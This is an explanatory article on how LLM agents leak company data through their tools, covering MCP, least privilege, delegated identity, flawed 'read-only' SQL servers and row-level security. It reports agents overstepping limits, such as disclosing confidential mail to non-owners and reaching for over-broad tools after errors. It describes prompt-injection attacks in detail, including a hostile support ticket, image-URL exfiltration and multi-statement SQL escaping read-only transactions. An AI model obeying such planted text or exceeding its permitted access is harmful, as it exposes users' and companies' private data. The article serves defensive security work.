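# Data leakage through the tools of LLM agents: access limits, read-only permissions and leaks that arise between tools

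## How an agent reaches company data, and what counts as a leak

Data leakage through agent tools occurs when an AI system with access to a company's records passes sensitive information to someone who should not have it. These systems are built on large language models (LLMs), which on their own can only generate text. Companies therefore connect them to customer records, billing databases, shared documents and email, so that they can look up an order or answer a complaint without staff carrying out each step. Sensitive data can then leak even if every tool works as intended and nobody exceeds their permissions. Engineers and researchers have proposed four broad remedies: restricting each tool, relying on the model and on human approval, enforcing rules on how data moves between tools, and auditing an agent's tools as one system.

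### The agent loop

The word "agent" had no settled meaning in computing for decades, and the programmer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions of it from Twitter users. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, chose a short one: an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool here is a function the agent can call, such as a customer-record lookup, a database query or an email sender. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the loop for tools that run on the developer's side:

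1. The application, which is the ordinary program between the user and the model, sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools.
2. The model produces either an answer or a structured request. The request names a tool and gives the values to pass to it, for instance a customer number.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the model a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's own response and the tool's output.
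5. The cycle repeats from the second step until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason, such as a length limit.

The model never runs anything itself, so permission checks happen outside it, in the application or in the system behind the tool. The text the model receives, called the context, grows with every round. Unless the application trims the context, a billing record from the first round is still there in the fourth, when the model may be composing an email. The model can then copy any part of that record into the values it passes to the email tool.

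Many companies build these connections with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). The MCP documentation distinguishes the host (the application that contains the model), the client (a connector inside the host) and the server (a program that offers one or more tools).

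A model learns about a tool from its definition. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard, a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs the tool expects. A server can vary its list of tools with the caller's credentials, for example to show fewer tools to a junior employee's agent. A tool's results may contain text, images, audio, links to files or structured data. The standard describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them based on the conversation, but it also recommends that a person be able to refuse a call.

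### What the tools return

A customer relationship management (CRM) system stores what a company knows about its customers, including contact details, sales in progress, complaints and free-text notes. Salesforce's *SObject Reads* documents a read-only MCP server for a CRM. The server's main tool runs a query that the model writes and returns the matching records with the fields the query names. Another tool searches for a term across several types of record at once. A third returns the records related to a given record, such as every contact at a client firm. It takes a record type, an identifier and a relationship but does not let the agent choose fields, so an agent that needs one job title cannot use it to request job titles alone. Free-text fields are a different problem because a complaint or note often contains whatever the customer typed.

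An SQL database stores data in tables of rows and columns and is queried in a language called SQL. The model writes the query, and the database returns the matching rows, which may be a single invoice or a whole table joined to another. Supabase, which hosts SQL databases, offers a read-only mode for its MCP server. In that mode, the server runs each query as a database user without write permission and switches off the other tools that make changes. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, counts table and column names as sensitive too, because they reveal what an organisation records about people.

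Document search returns the passages that most closely resemble a question. Developers use it for retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application adds relevant passages to the model's context so that the model can base its answer on them. Microsoft's *Retrieve grounding data* describes an interface that searches a company's files in Microsoft's storage services, SharePoint and OneDrive, and returns up to 25 results per query. Each result contains the file's address and one or more extracts, usually with a relevance score, and can include a sensitivity label. The search covers only content that the calling user has permission to open.

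That restriction applies to the person, however, and does little to limit access to what the task requires. Microsoft advises developers to send all the returned extracts to the model. In the company's sample response, extracts from a guide to the office network come with a "Confidential" label, but the label is just data returned alongside the text. A developer can limit the search to one site or one author, but if the filter contains a syntax error, the search runs unfiltered.

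### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Customer notes, database rows and document extracts all end up in the same context as the user's request and the developer's instructions. Applications label each stretch of text with a role, such as "user" or "tool", and developers train models to treat tool output as information, not as orders. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer where a piece of text came from more by how it sounds than by its label.

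Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in material the agent reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter's own software passes the sentence to the model.

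Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in 2022, after an older attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and a careless website runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. An LLM offers no such separation, since it predicts the next token from everything that came before. David C therefore suspects that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

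Prompt injection does not always succeed, because a model can respond differently to the same text on two occasions and developers can make success less likely. It differs from jailbreaking, in which the user gets the model to break its maker's rules. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, even though it puts their own or their customers' data at risk.

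Whether an injection can lead to theft depends on what else the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published that June, named three ingredients which together let an attacker steal data:

- **Private data.** The agent can call a private source, meaning a tool that returns data some recipients must not see.
- **Untrusted text.** The agent has an entry point, a tool or field through which outsiders' words reach the model.
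- **A way out.** The agent has an exit, which is any tool or display feature that can carry data to an outsider.

An email inbox supplies the first two at once, because it holds private correspondence and anyone can write to it. Sending a message is an obvious exit, but loading an image can also be one, and it is easier to overlook. A mail program or chat window displays an image by requesting it from the web address in the message. Whoever runs that server receives the full address, including any text the message's writer added to it. Clicking a link also sends its full address to the server.

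Willison lists fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, including products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, in most cases by closing the exit. That record supports the three-part account, since removing one ingredient was usually enough to stop the theft even though the model could still read and follow hostile text. It is less reassuring for a company that assembles its own set of tools, because no single vendor controls all the exits. Model Context Protocol (2026) similarly explains on its official blog that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk belongs to the session rather than any one server. A single server can also supply all three ingredients, as Willison observed of GitHub's MCP server. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison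 (2025) relayed the same finding about Supabase's server when it has permission to write.

### Three kinds of leak

The best-known kind of leak is theft through injected text, which requires an attacker. Two other kinds can happen without any hostile text, so filtering out every injection would not prevent them.

In over-exposure, the agent sends a recipient more data than the user intended or the task needs. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, describe a user who asked an agent to take the date and amount of a payment from a transaction record and email them to an auditor. The agent's file-reading tool returned the full record, and the agent emailed the auditor the card number and security code as well. Nobody had attacked anything, and both tools had done their jobs. Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data, $D_{OE}$, as follows:

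$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

Here $D_{total}$ is everything the agent retrieved at the source and $D_{trans}$ is what it transmitted. $D_{int}$ is what the user meant to send, and $D_{nec}$ is what the task strictly requires. The formula gives the transmitted data that came from the source and was neither necessary nor intended. In the auditor's case, this excludes the date and the amount and leaves the card number and the code.

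$D_{nec}$ is the hard term to determine, because necessity depends on the task and no database column records it. Lin and colleagues have a panel of language models vote on which data is necessary, so the measure is only as good as the panel's judgement. Their formula also measures exposure against what the user intended. If an employee deliberately has an agent send out a colleague's salary, the salary belongs to $D_{int}$ and does not count as over-exposure.

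Cases like the salary belong to the third kind of leak, disclosure to a user who lacks the right to see the data. This happens because an agent often has broader permissions than the person talking to it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave an agent charge of its owner's mailbox, in which they had planted sensitive details, and then had someone other than the owner request emails. The agent complied and returned confidential messages without redacting them. The agent was entitled to read the mail, so the mailbox tool had no basis for refusing access. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a test of agents that work in CRM systems, includes equally direct requests, in which a user asks for another customer's phone number or order details, internal performance figures, or confidential company knowledge.

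Over-exposure and disclosure to the wrong user can be hard to tell apart in practice. In one task from *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for agents, the agent receives a request in a regulator's name for the "full package" on a case and must withhold the protected fields. A regulator might well have a right to part of the file. An agent that sends all of it has either answered a legitimate request too generously or given protected data to someone without the right to it, depending on the field.

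Whether a disclosure is a leak depends on its context as well as the data, so permission to read a field does not settle whether an agent may share it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) contains tasks in which a customer asks an ordinary question and a confidential value sits beside the answer, such as the company's estimate of how likely that customer is to leave. A correct reply answers the question and omits the value without denying that it exists. In two further tasks, the value is a score for the risk that a customer will not renew. Internal messages in the first remind staff to keep the score from customers, while those in the second announce that the company now shares it. Disclosing the score is therefore a leak in the first task and the right answer in the second. Lahjouji and Colaco connect such judgements with contextual integrity, a theory of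 privacy under which the acceptability of a disclosure depends on who sends the information, who receives it and what norms govern the exchange.

### A support agent with four tools

A software company might use an agent to answer customers' support tickets. The agent can look up customers in the CRM system, where each record has a notes field. Staff paste customers' emails into this field and the company's web form automatically adds complaints, so customers wrote much of the text in it. The agent can also query the internal billing database, which holds every customer's invoices, payments and negotiated discounts. It can search the files that support staff share, from public help pages to internal guidance on refunds. A reply tool sends the agent's answer to the customer, whose mail program displays any images in the message.

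| Tool | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| CRM lookup | Read customer records, including the notes field | Edit or delete records |
| Billing query | Run SQL queries that read the billing tables | Change any row, or reach other databases |
| Document search | Return extracts from files shared with support staff | Open other files, or edit any file |
| Reply | Send a message, with images if needed, to the customer on the open ticket | Send to any other address |

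These permissions are a reasonable attempt to apply the principle of least privilege, which is that a program gets only the access its job requires. Three of the tools cannot change anything, and the fourth can send messages to only one person.

In a routine case, a customer asks why the latest invoice is higher than the one before. The agent looks up the customer's record, reads the two invoices, searches the shared files for the pricing rules and replies in one sentence that an introductory discount has ended. When the agent calls the reply tool, its context contains the customer's record with all its notes, the billing rows and several extracts from internal files.

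## The case for restricting each tool separately

Giving the support agent less to read is the most direct way to keep it from leaking the extra data in its context. If the billing tool can return only one customer's invoices, neither injected text nor a badly written summary can make the agent disclose another customer's. The application or the database enforces this limit, so it holds regardless of the model's input or output.

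Computer scientists formulated the principle of least privilege in 1975, when many people's programs shared a single machine, and applied it to both users and programs. Limited privileges reduce the damage from an accident or error and leave fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. The same scientists recommended that a system refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a rule usually leads to a refusal, which a user soon reports, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions can let people in unnoticed.

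Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, point out that an agent normally runs as a single party with full access to all its tools and data. An operating system isolates an untrusted program, but nothing separates the contents of an agent's context, so malicious text there can influence calls to every tool.

In symbols, the data within reach of an agent with a set of tools $T$ is

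$$R = \bigcup_{t \in T} (S_t \cap P_t)$$

where $S_t$ is what the credential for tool $t$ allows and $P_t$ is what the account behind that credential may see. The agent cannot leak anything outside $R$, apart from what users themselves type into the conversation. A company can shrink $R$ by removing a tool, by narrowing a credential or by reducing an account's permissions. The union matters too, because an attacker who manipulates the agent gains the combined powers of all its tools, as *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns.

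### Which tools the agent gets

Many MCP servers offer far more tools than any one job requires. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server has over 90, ranging from harmless tools that read proposed code changes to ones that delete files or erase logs. Most host applications give users no easy way to select a safe subset. Almost all also adopt new tools automatically when a server adds them, so an agent can gain a deletion tool after the company has approved the server.

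A company that gives an agent both broad and narrow tools relies on the model to pick the narrow ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so in 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete it. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also opens email and files. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

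The models were more likely to use broad tools after narrow ones failed. The researchers made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a lost connection, but the models could still retry or switch to another narrow tool. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to a broad tool in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. This happened without anyone attacking the agents, and instructions to prefer narrow tools had limited effect once errors occurred. Later models may choose better, but withholding the broad tool works with any model.

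### Tokens and the Salesloft Drift theft

Each remaining tool needs a credential. Business software commonly uses OAuth, a standard that lets an account holder grant a program limited access without giving it a password. The program receives an access token, which it presents with every request. The token's scopes list what the program may do, such as read contacts but not send email. Access tokens often expire quickly, but a program that also holds a refresh token can obtain new ones and keep its access.

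The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) follow least privilege at the start of a session, when the server names the scopes a request needs so that the client can ask for only those. When a later request needs more, the client asks again and should include the scopes it already has, to avoid losing permissions that other operations need. Permissions can therefore accumulate during a long task. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees MCP, notes that a user consents only once, when granting the token, while the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. A narrow scope limits what the agent can do under that outdated consent.

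A large theft in August 2025 shows how much can depend on these details. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies connect to their Salesforce CRM systems and other software. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* recounts how intruders entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for those connections. According to Google's account of the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thieves counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in customers' systems from 8 to 18 August and exported large volumes of data. One of their queries requested up to 10,000 support cases. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud.

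Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace pending an investigation. The thieves presented the tokens directly to Salesforce, without using hostile text to deceive a model, so a better-behaved chat agent would not have prevented the theft.

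Limits on where a token worked and what it opened did make a difference. The thieves also had tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, they could reach only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, and no others in those companies. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried a stolen token on Okta's own Salesforce system and failed because the system accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta sells identity software and promotes such controls, but it bases its account on failed attempts found in its logs. The company also recommends binding each token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. Thieves repeated the method in October 2025 with tokens from Gainsight,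 another supplier whose software connects to Salesforce, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that its controls worked again.

After the Drift theft, Security Boulevard's *Breach of Salesloft Drift OAuth tokens leads to Salesforce data theft* (2025) advised companies to avoid full-access scopes and to limit the types of record and the fields that a connected app can read. With a token that had no access to support cases, the thieves could not have exported any. Narrower tokens would have reduced the loss but not prevented it, because the thieves could still have taken whatever data Drift needed for its work.

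### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can act through a shared service account, which belongs to a program and usually has enough access to serve all of that program's users. It can instead use a delegated identity, presenting a token issued on behalf of the person making the request. The system behind the tool then applies that person's permissions.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of the danger of a shared account. At Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, a compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

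The compiler had both the user's authority and its own, and it had no way to specify which to use for a given file. An agent with a service account is in the same position. Suppose an employee who is not allowed to open the salary files asks the agent what a colleague earns. The personnel system receives the request from the service account, which is allowed to open them, and returns the figure. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that lets staff obtain source code they have no permission to open themselves. Anyone who takes over an employee's account also gains the agent's wider access.

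Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and authorises its use. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not pass one for the billing file without access to that file. Delegated tokens offer similar protection, because an employee cannot lend an agent permissions that the employee lacks. But companies need extra infrastructure to issue and manage the tokens, Goel notes, and narrow scopes can complicate work that crosses several systems.

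Delegation also gives the agent any excess access the employee has. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, found that workers used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days and opened 9% of the sensitive data available to them. Cyera, Oso's partner in the research, found that excess access in Salesforce systems was worse than the average across companies. Both companies sell products in this area, and a permission unused for 90 days may still be needed for an annual audit. Even so, an employee who never looks through old contracts poses little risk to them, while an agent searching with the same permissions may retrieve them in seconds. The employee's permissions should therefore be the upper limit on the agent's access, with narrower scopes for particular tasks.

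### BodySnatcher

Delegation works only if the system verifies who is making a request. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use for IT requests and other internal work. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher. ServiceNow's chatbot had an interface for messages from outside programs, and the AI connections to it shipped with the same secret for every customer. Anyone with that secret could act as any user by supplying the user's email address, without a password or a second check.

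On its own, this would have let an attacker do little more than send fraudulent messages to support staff, because the replies went to an address the attacker did not control. But the interface could also start AI agents, and ServiceNow supplied one that could create records in any table. In AppOmni's demonstration, an outsider used this agent to create an administrator account, confirming each change when the agent paused for approval. The account would have given access to nearly everything the organisation stored.

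AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared credentials and removing the agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The main failure was in the identity check, because the system applied the impersonated user's permissions correctly but to the wrong person. Least privilege would still have limited the damage, because an attacker could do little by impersonating a user without such a powerful agent. GCVE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-12420*, lists the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges".

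### Rows, columns and the support agent

The narrowest limits belong in the data store. A database can attach a condition to a table so that a given session receives only one customer's rows, whatever query the model writes. It can also withhold columns, such as internal credit ratings. A read-only mode does not by itself reduce what the agent can read. Row and column limits also address a common example of excessive access that *MCP-38* lists, in which a Salesforce tool can retrieve any record although it needs only sales opportunities.

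For the support agent, the natural limit is the customer on the open ticket. The application must take the customer's number from the ticket and set it for the session. If the model supplied the number, injected text could persuade it to supply a different one. With such limits, the four tools might work as follows:

| Tool | Narrower limit | What the agent can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| CRM lookup | The ticket's customer only, without internal ratings or sales forecasts | Staff comments in the notes field |
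| Billing query | The same customer's invoices and payments for the past year | Those invoices and payments |
| Document search | Public help pages and current pricing rules | Anything that staff file there by mistake |
| Reply | The ticket's customer only, with images from the company's own server | Anything in the context |

If the company has 50,000 customers, each session can now reach the billing records of only one customer instead of all 50,000. A hostile note can no longer make the agent fetch a competitor's discount, because the database will not return it. The agent can still answer the routine question about a higher invoice. However, it cannot consult the internal refund guidance or compare two accounts that belong to the same firm, so it has to pass those tickets to staff.

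Some harm is still possible when each tool is restricted. The notes field contains both customers' words and staff comments, and a column limit can withhold the whole field but cannot separate the two. If the agent can read the field, it might repeat an unflattering comment to the customer it describes. Someone who takes over a customer's email account can also open a ticket and receive that customer's billing history.

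The restriction on images also matters. If replies could load images from anywhere, a stranger could file a complaint in a customer's name that tells the agent to put the customer's billing details into an image address on the stranger's server. The row limit would confine each theft to one customer, but the stranger could plant the same text in many records and collect the data one ticket at a time.

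### How many companies have tried it

Defenders of this approach can argue that the leaks critics cite, in which every tool stayed within its permissions, are weak evidence against restricting tools properly, because those permissions were usually far too broad. Survey data from 2026 support them on how rarely companies do so. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports research by Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates in which 33% of companies provision agents with least privilege, while 94% are confident that their agents have no excess access. Companies without least privilege rely on broader standing permissions, which they review periodically, rarely or never. The survey covered 202 IT and security leaders, and 65% of organisations reported an agent acting outside its intended scope, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left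 exposed by AI agent access, study finds*.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports similar results from 228 survey responses from January. Of the respondents, 74% said that agents often receive more access than necessary, 43% used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Cequence also sells security products, so neither survey comes from a disinterested source.

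Evidence from program code is less affected by that problem. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers to see whether each one checked who was calling before it carried out a sensitive operation. The analysis software traced the path from a tool call to the operation and made test calls where the code was unclear. In 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, authorization was missing, or the server stored one caller's authorization and reused it for others. Anyone who can reach such a server over the network can get it to misuse its own permissions, a flaw known as the confused deputy problem. The 1975 paper that set out least privilege had already advised suspicion of systems that remember the result of an earlier permission check. An outsider can attack an insecure server only if they can connect to it, and the figure covers published servers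 rather than companies' own installations.

Poor scoping may also persist because good limits are hard to write. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared case-by-case approval, an automatic mode and permission policies written in advance among 113 people without professional software backgrounds. The written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. They led to fewer permission requests than case-by-case approval but did not reliably save time overall. Security engineers might write better policies, although they would have to predict what an agent will need for future tasks.

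The most direct evidence that restriction helps comes from a survey by Teleport, another vendor of access controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports an incident rate of 76% among organisations whose AI systems had excess privileges and 17% among those with least-privilege controls. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to the controls, because organisations that restrict access carefully may be careful in other ways too. InfoQ (2026) adds that the organisations most confident in their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of the less confident ones, which suggests that a company's confidence in its permissions is a poor guide to their quality.

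## What read-only database access prevents, and what it leaves open

Companies that connect an agent to a database often start with read-only mode. An agent that cannot write cannot delete an invoices table, change a price or create an administrator account for a stranger. Blocking writes can also stop leaks, because an agent that can write to a table visible to outsiders can put private data there. However, several widely used tools offered a read-only mode that allowed writes. Even when the mode works, the agent can read everything its account can read.

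### Four places to block writes

The simplest method is for the tool to check a query's text before passing it to the database. Most SQL queries that read data begin with SELECT, so some tools accept any text that starts that way. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an MCP server with this check. The software that carried its queries to the database accepted several statements at once, so a destructive statement could follow a harmless SELECT.

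Other tools search the query text for forbidden words. The researcher Sawicki tested one such tool in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and MySQL databases, and renamed a table through this "read-only" tool in three official releases.

A parser is more thorough because it breaks the query into its grammatical parts and lets the tool approve each one, but it can still miss something. The news site Forkast describes a Postgres tool that checked function names against an approved list only in certain parts of a query. A forbidden function elsewhere in the query could return files from the database machine, including passwords and encryption keys. The security company Akamai found another gap in the MCP server for Apache Doris, an analytics database. The server validated only the first part of each query and put an unchecked value in front of the query before running it.

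With either kind of check, the tool and the database interpret the query separately, so an attacker can get past the check with a query that the two interpret differently. A list of forbidden words also permits any statement the tool's developers forgot to forbid, which is the opposite of the 1975 advice to refuse anything that no rule allows.

A tool can instead open a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database handles as a unit, and in a read-only one the database itself rejects changes to its tables. This avoids the problem of two interpretations, but the protection lasts only while the transaction is open.

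The fourth option is the database role, which is the account the tool logs in with. The database checks every operation against the role's permissions. If the role may only select rows from three tables, an instruction to delete one of those tables fails however the attacker words it.

### The flaw in Anthropic's Postgres server

Anthropic released a reference MCP server for Postgres, a popular open-source SQL database, in November 2024. It relied on a read-only transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how the server handled each query:

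1. It took a database connection from a pool that different calls shared.
2. It opened a read-only transaction.
3. It ran the SQL that the model had written.
4. It rolled back the transaction, which ended it and undid any changes, and returned the connection to the pool.

The third step accepted several statements at once, so the first statement could end the transaction and the database would then run the rest with all the permissions of the server's role. In Datadog's demonstration, a chatbot user asked the agent to run a hostile query for a supposed migration. The agent passed the query on, and the database deleted every table.

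Datadog recommends a role with few permissions in any case, and such a role would have stopped the deletion. But successive calls could still share a connection and its settings. An attacker could set a time limit of one millisecond, after which almost any query on that connection would fail, even for other users. To fix both problems, the server sends each query as a prepared statement, which allows only one statement, and closes the connection after every call.

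A researcher had reported the flaw eight days after the server's release. Datadog's engineers found it independently and sent Anthropic a patch in April 2025. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, applied the patch to its own copy of the server within a day. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, but never published the repaired version as a package. Archiving the project did little to stop the flawed package's use. In August it still had about 21,000 downloads a week from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and another 1,000 from Docker Hub. Automated builds can download a package repeatedly, so those figures do not measure how many companies were exposed.

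### Amazon's two bulletins

Amazon Web Services (AWS) published two warnings about its own Postgres server in September 2026. The first, *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), describes an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. An outsider could plant SQL in material that a legitimate user's agent later processed, and so change data despite the read-only setting. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, a blog post about the same flaw, adds that read-only mode was the default and that the list had missed several Postgres functions.

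Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a worse consequence. On servers that customers ran themselves, planted SQL could make the database run operating-system commands. The database role had to be a superuser, which is exempt from the database's permission checks, or have specific permission to run programs. Such commands could also send data over the network, even if nobody had given the agent a way to do so. Version 1.1.7 of the server fixed both flaws.

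In both bulletins, AWS calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges the "strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives. For read-only use, the role should be able to connect to the database and select data from the parts the agent needs. AWS also recommends making read-only transactions the role's default and keeping the text check as a second layer of defence.

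The database role an agent uses matters even inside a read-only transaction. *讓 AI Agent 唯讀連 PostgreSQL* (libredb, 2026), a Taiwanese forum post by the maintainer of the open-source database tool LibreDB Studio, reports tests of Postgres 18. Inside a read-only transaction, a superuser could still write query results to a file on the server, run a program and read the server's files. LibreDB Studio therefore refuses to connect as a superuser or as a member of any of three roles with such powers. The maintainer points out two gaps in this check. It runs only when a connection opens, so it misses permissions granted later. It also looks at role membership, so it misses a role with direct permission to use a file-reading function.

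These flaws are common. In a September conference talk, *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, Hildebrand (2026) reports examining 19 "read-only" SQL MCP servers and finding vulnerabilities in 18, each within 30 minutes. Hildebrand warns that a customer-service chatbot with such a server might let someone change prices or passwords. A company should therefore not rely on the "read-only" label. It can check the agent's access by logging in to a test copy of the database with the agent's credentials and trying to change a row.

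Datadog attributes the problem to how broad the tools are. Programmers normally fix the form of a query and let users supply only values, such as an invoice number, but agent developers often want a tool that will run any query. A company whose agent answers a few predictable questions can still use fixed queries, and will have much less to check.

### Row-level security

Even with a correctly configured read-only role, the support agent can look up a competitor's discount, because reading it changes nothing in the database. Row-level security in the database prevents this by limiting the billing tool to one customer's rows.

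An administrator writes a policy, which is the condition that a row must meet. If $Q(r)$ means that row $r$ matches the query and $P(r,u)$ means that the policy allows user $u$ to see that row, the database works with

$$\{\, r : Q(r) \wedge P(r,u) \,\}$$

The model can write any $Q$ it likes, but the result stays within $P$.

The protection depends on the database having the right value for $u$. In one common design, the application stores the customer's number as a setting on the database connection, and the policy reads it from there. If the setting lasts for the whole connection, and the application reuses that connection, the next customer's request can run with the previous customer's number. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, calls this the most common mistake that Vivek's company, which sells database dashboards, encounters in software that serves several customers. To prevent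 it, the setting should expire with each transaction.

An agent that writes its own SQL may be able to change the setting with a query. According to HOL, one of the functions missing from Amazon's list does this. If a policy relies on a setting that the agent can change, an attacker can use injected text to choose whose rows the agent receives. A separate database role for each customer avoids this weakness but takes more work to administer.

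AWS warns that superusers bypass row-level security, and they can also read the database's stored credentials. Other deployments don't distinguish between users at all. *From SQL Server On-Premises to Claude Desktop*, a SQLServerCentral tutorial, describes how to build an MCP server with one read-only account, so everyone who uses the server can see the same data. The sample database came with row-level security, which the author turns off for simplicity. The tutorial openly sets security aside, but a company that copied it would give a trainee the same read access as a manager. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists such shared accounts among eight weaknesses of agents that analyse data.

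### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack that combined hostile text with an account exempt from row-level security. The target was a test system on Supabase, a database host whose MCP server has a read-only mode. The system stored support tickets, and three parties used it with different roles, according to the security company Pomerium. Row-level security limited customers to creating a ticket and adding messages to it. Support staff could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. A developer's agent, running in the code editor Cursor, connected with Supabase's "service role", which bypasses row-level security by design.

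The attacker, acting as a customer, filed a ticket containing instructions for the agent. The developer then made an ordinary request for the agent to list the latest tickets. According to Willison, the agent could then read a private table of integration tokens (credentials for other services) and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker only had to reopen the ticket to see them. The tokens, the attacker's instructions and the message that exposed the tokens were all stored in the same database, which the agent accessed through a single server.

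Read-only mode would have blocked that route, because the agent could not have added the message. The agent could still have read the tokens and repeated them in its answer to the developer, but the attacker would have needed another way to collect them, such as a web or email tool in the same Cursor session. Willison credits Supabase for recommending read-only mode in its documentation but calls the remaining risk "enormous".

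The tokens would have been better protected if the agent had connected with the support staff's role. The agent could still have read the hostile ticket and replied to it, but it could not have opened the token table, so the tokens would have been safe whatever other tools the developer had connected. A developer may need wider access to repair the database, but listing tickets does not require it.

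### Supabase's reply

Supabase replied that September, in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. The demonstration is therefore evidence of what could happen, and no actual theft is known. The lack of reports is only limited reassurance, though, because the database would record such a theft as ordinary queries from an authorised account.

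Supabase also objected to the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. The company wrote that the database still enforces its policies, although an MCP server may operate with higher privileges, as it did in this case. This is accurate, but the policies do not protect someone who connects an agent through the service role, because they do not restrict that role. Supabase added that the risk comes from how language models use tools and affects any database an agent can reach.

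In its reply, Supabase said it had wrapped query results in warnings to the model not to follow instructions in the results, and had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to deceive. It had also experimented with models that classify dangerous content. These measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", and Supabase concluded that guardrails alone were not enough. Prompt injection remained its main concern even in read-only mode.

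Supabase's main recommendation was that developers should never connect an agent directly to production data, the live records of a working business. They should instead use development or staging databases, or data with the identifying details removed. An agent taken over by hostile text would then have no valuable data to leak. Supabase acknowledged that many people who build software mainly by prompting AI have no separate test database and work directly on the live one.

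The company's other recommendations were to:

- turn off groups of tools that the agent does not need;
- log every query;
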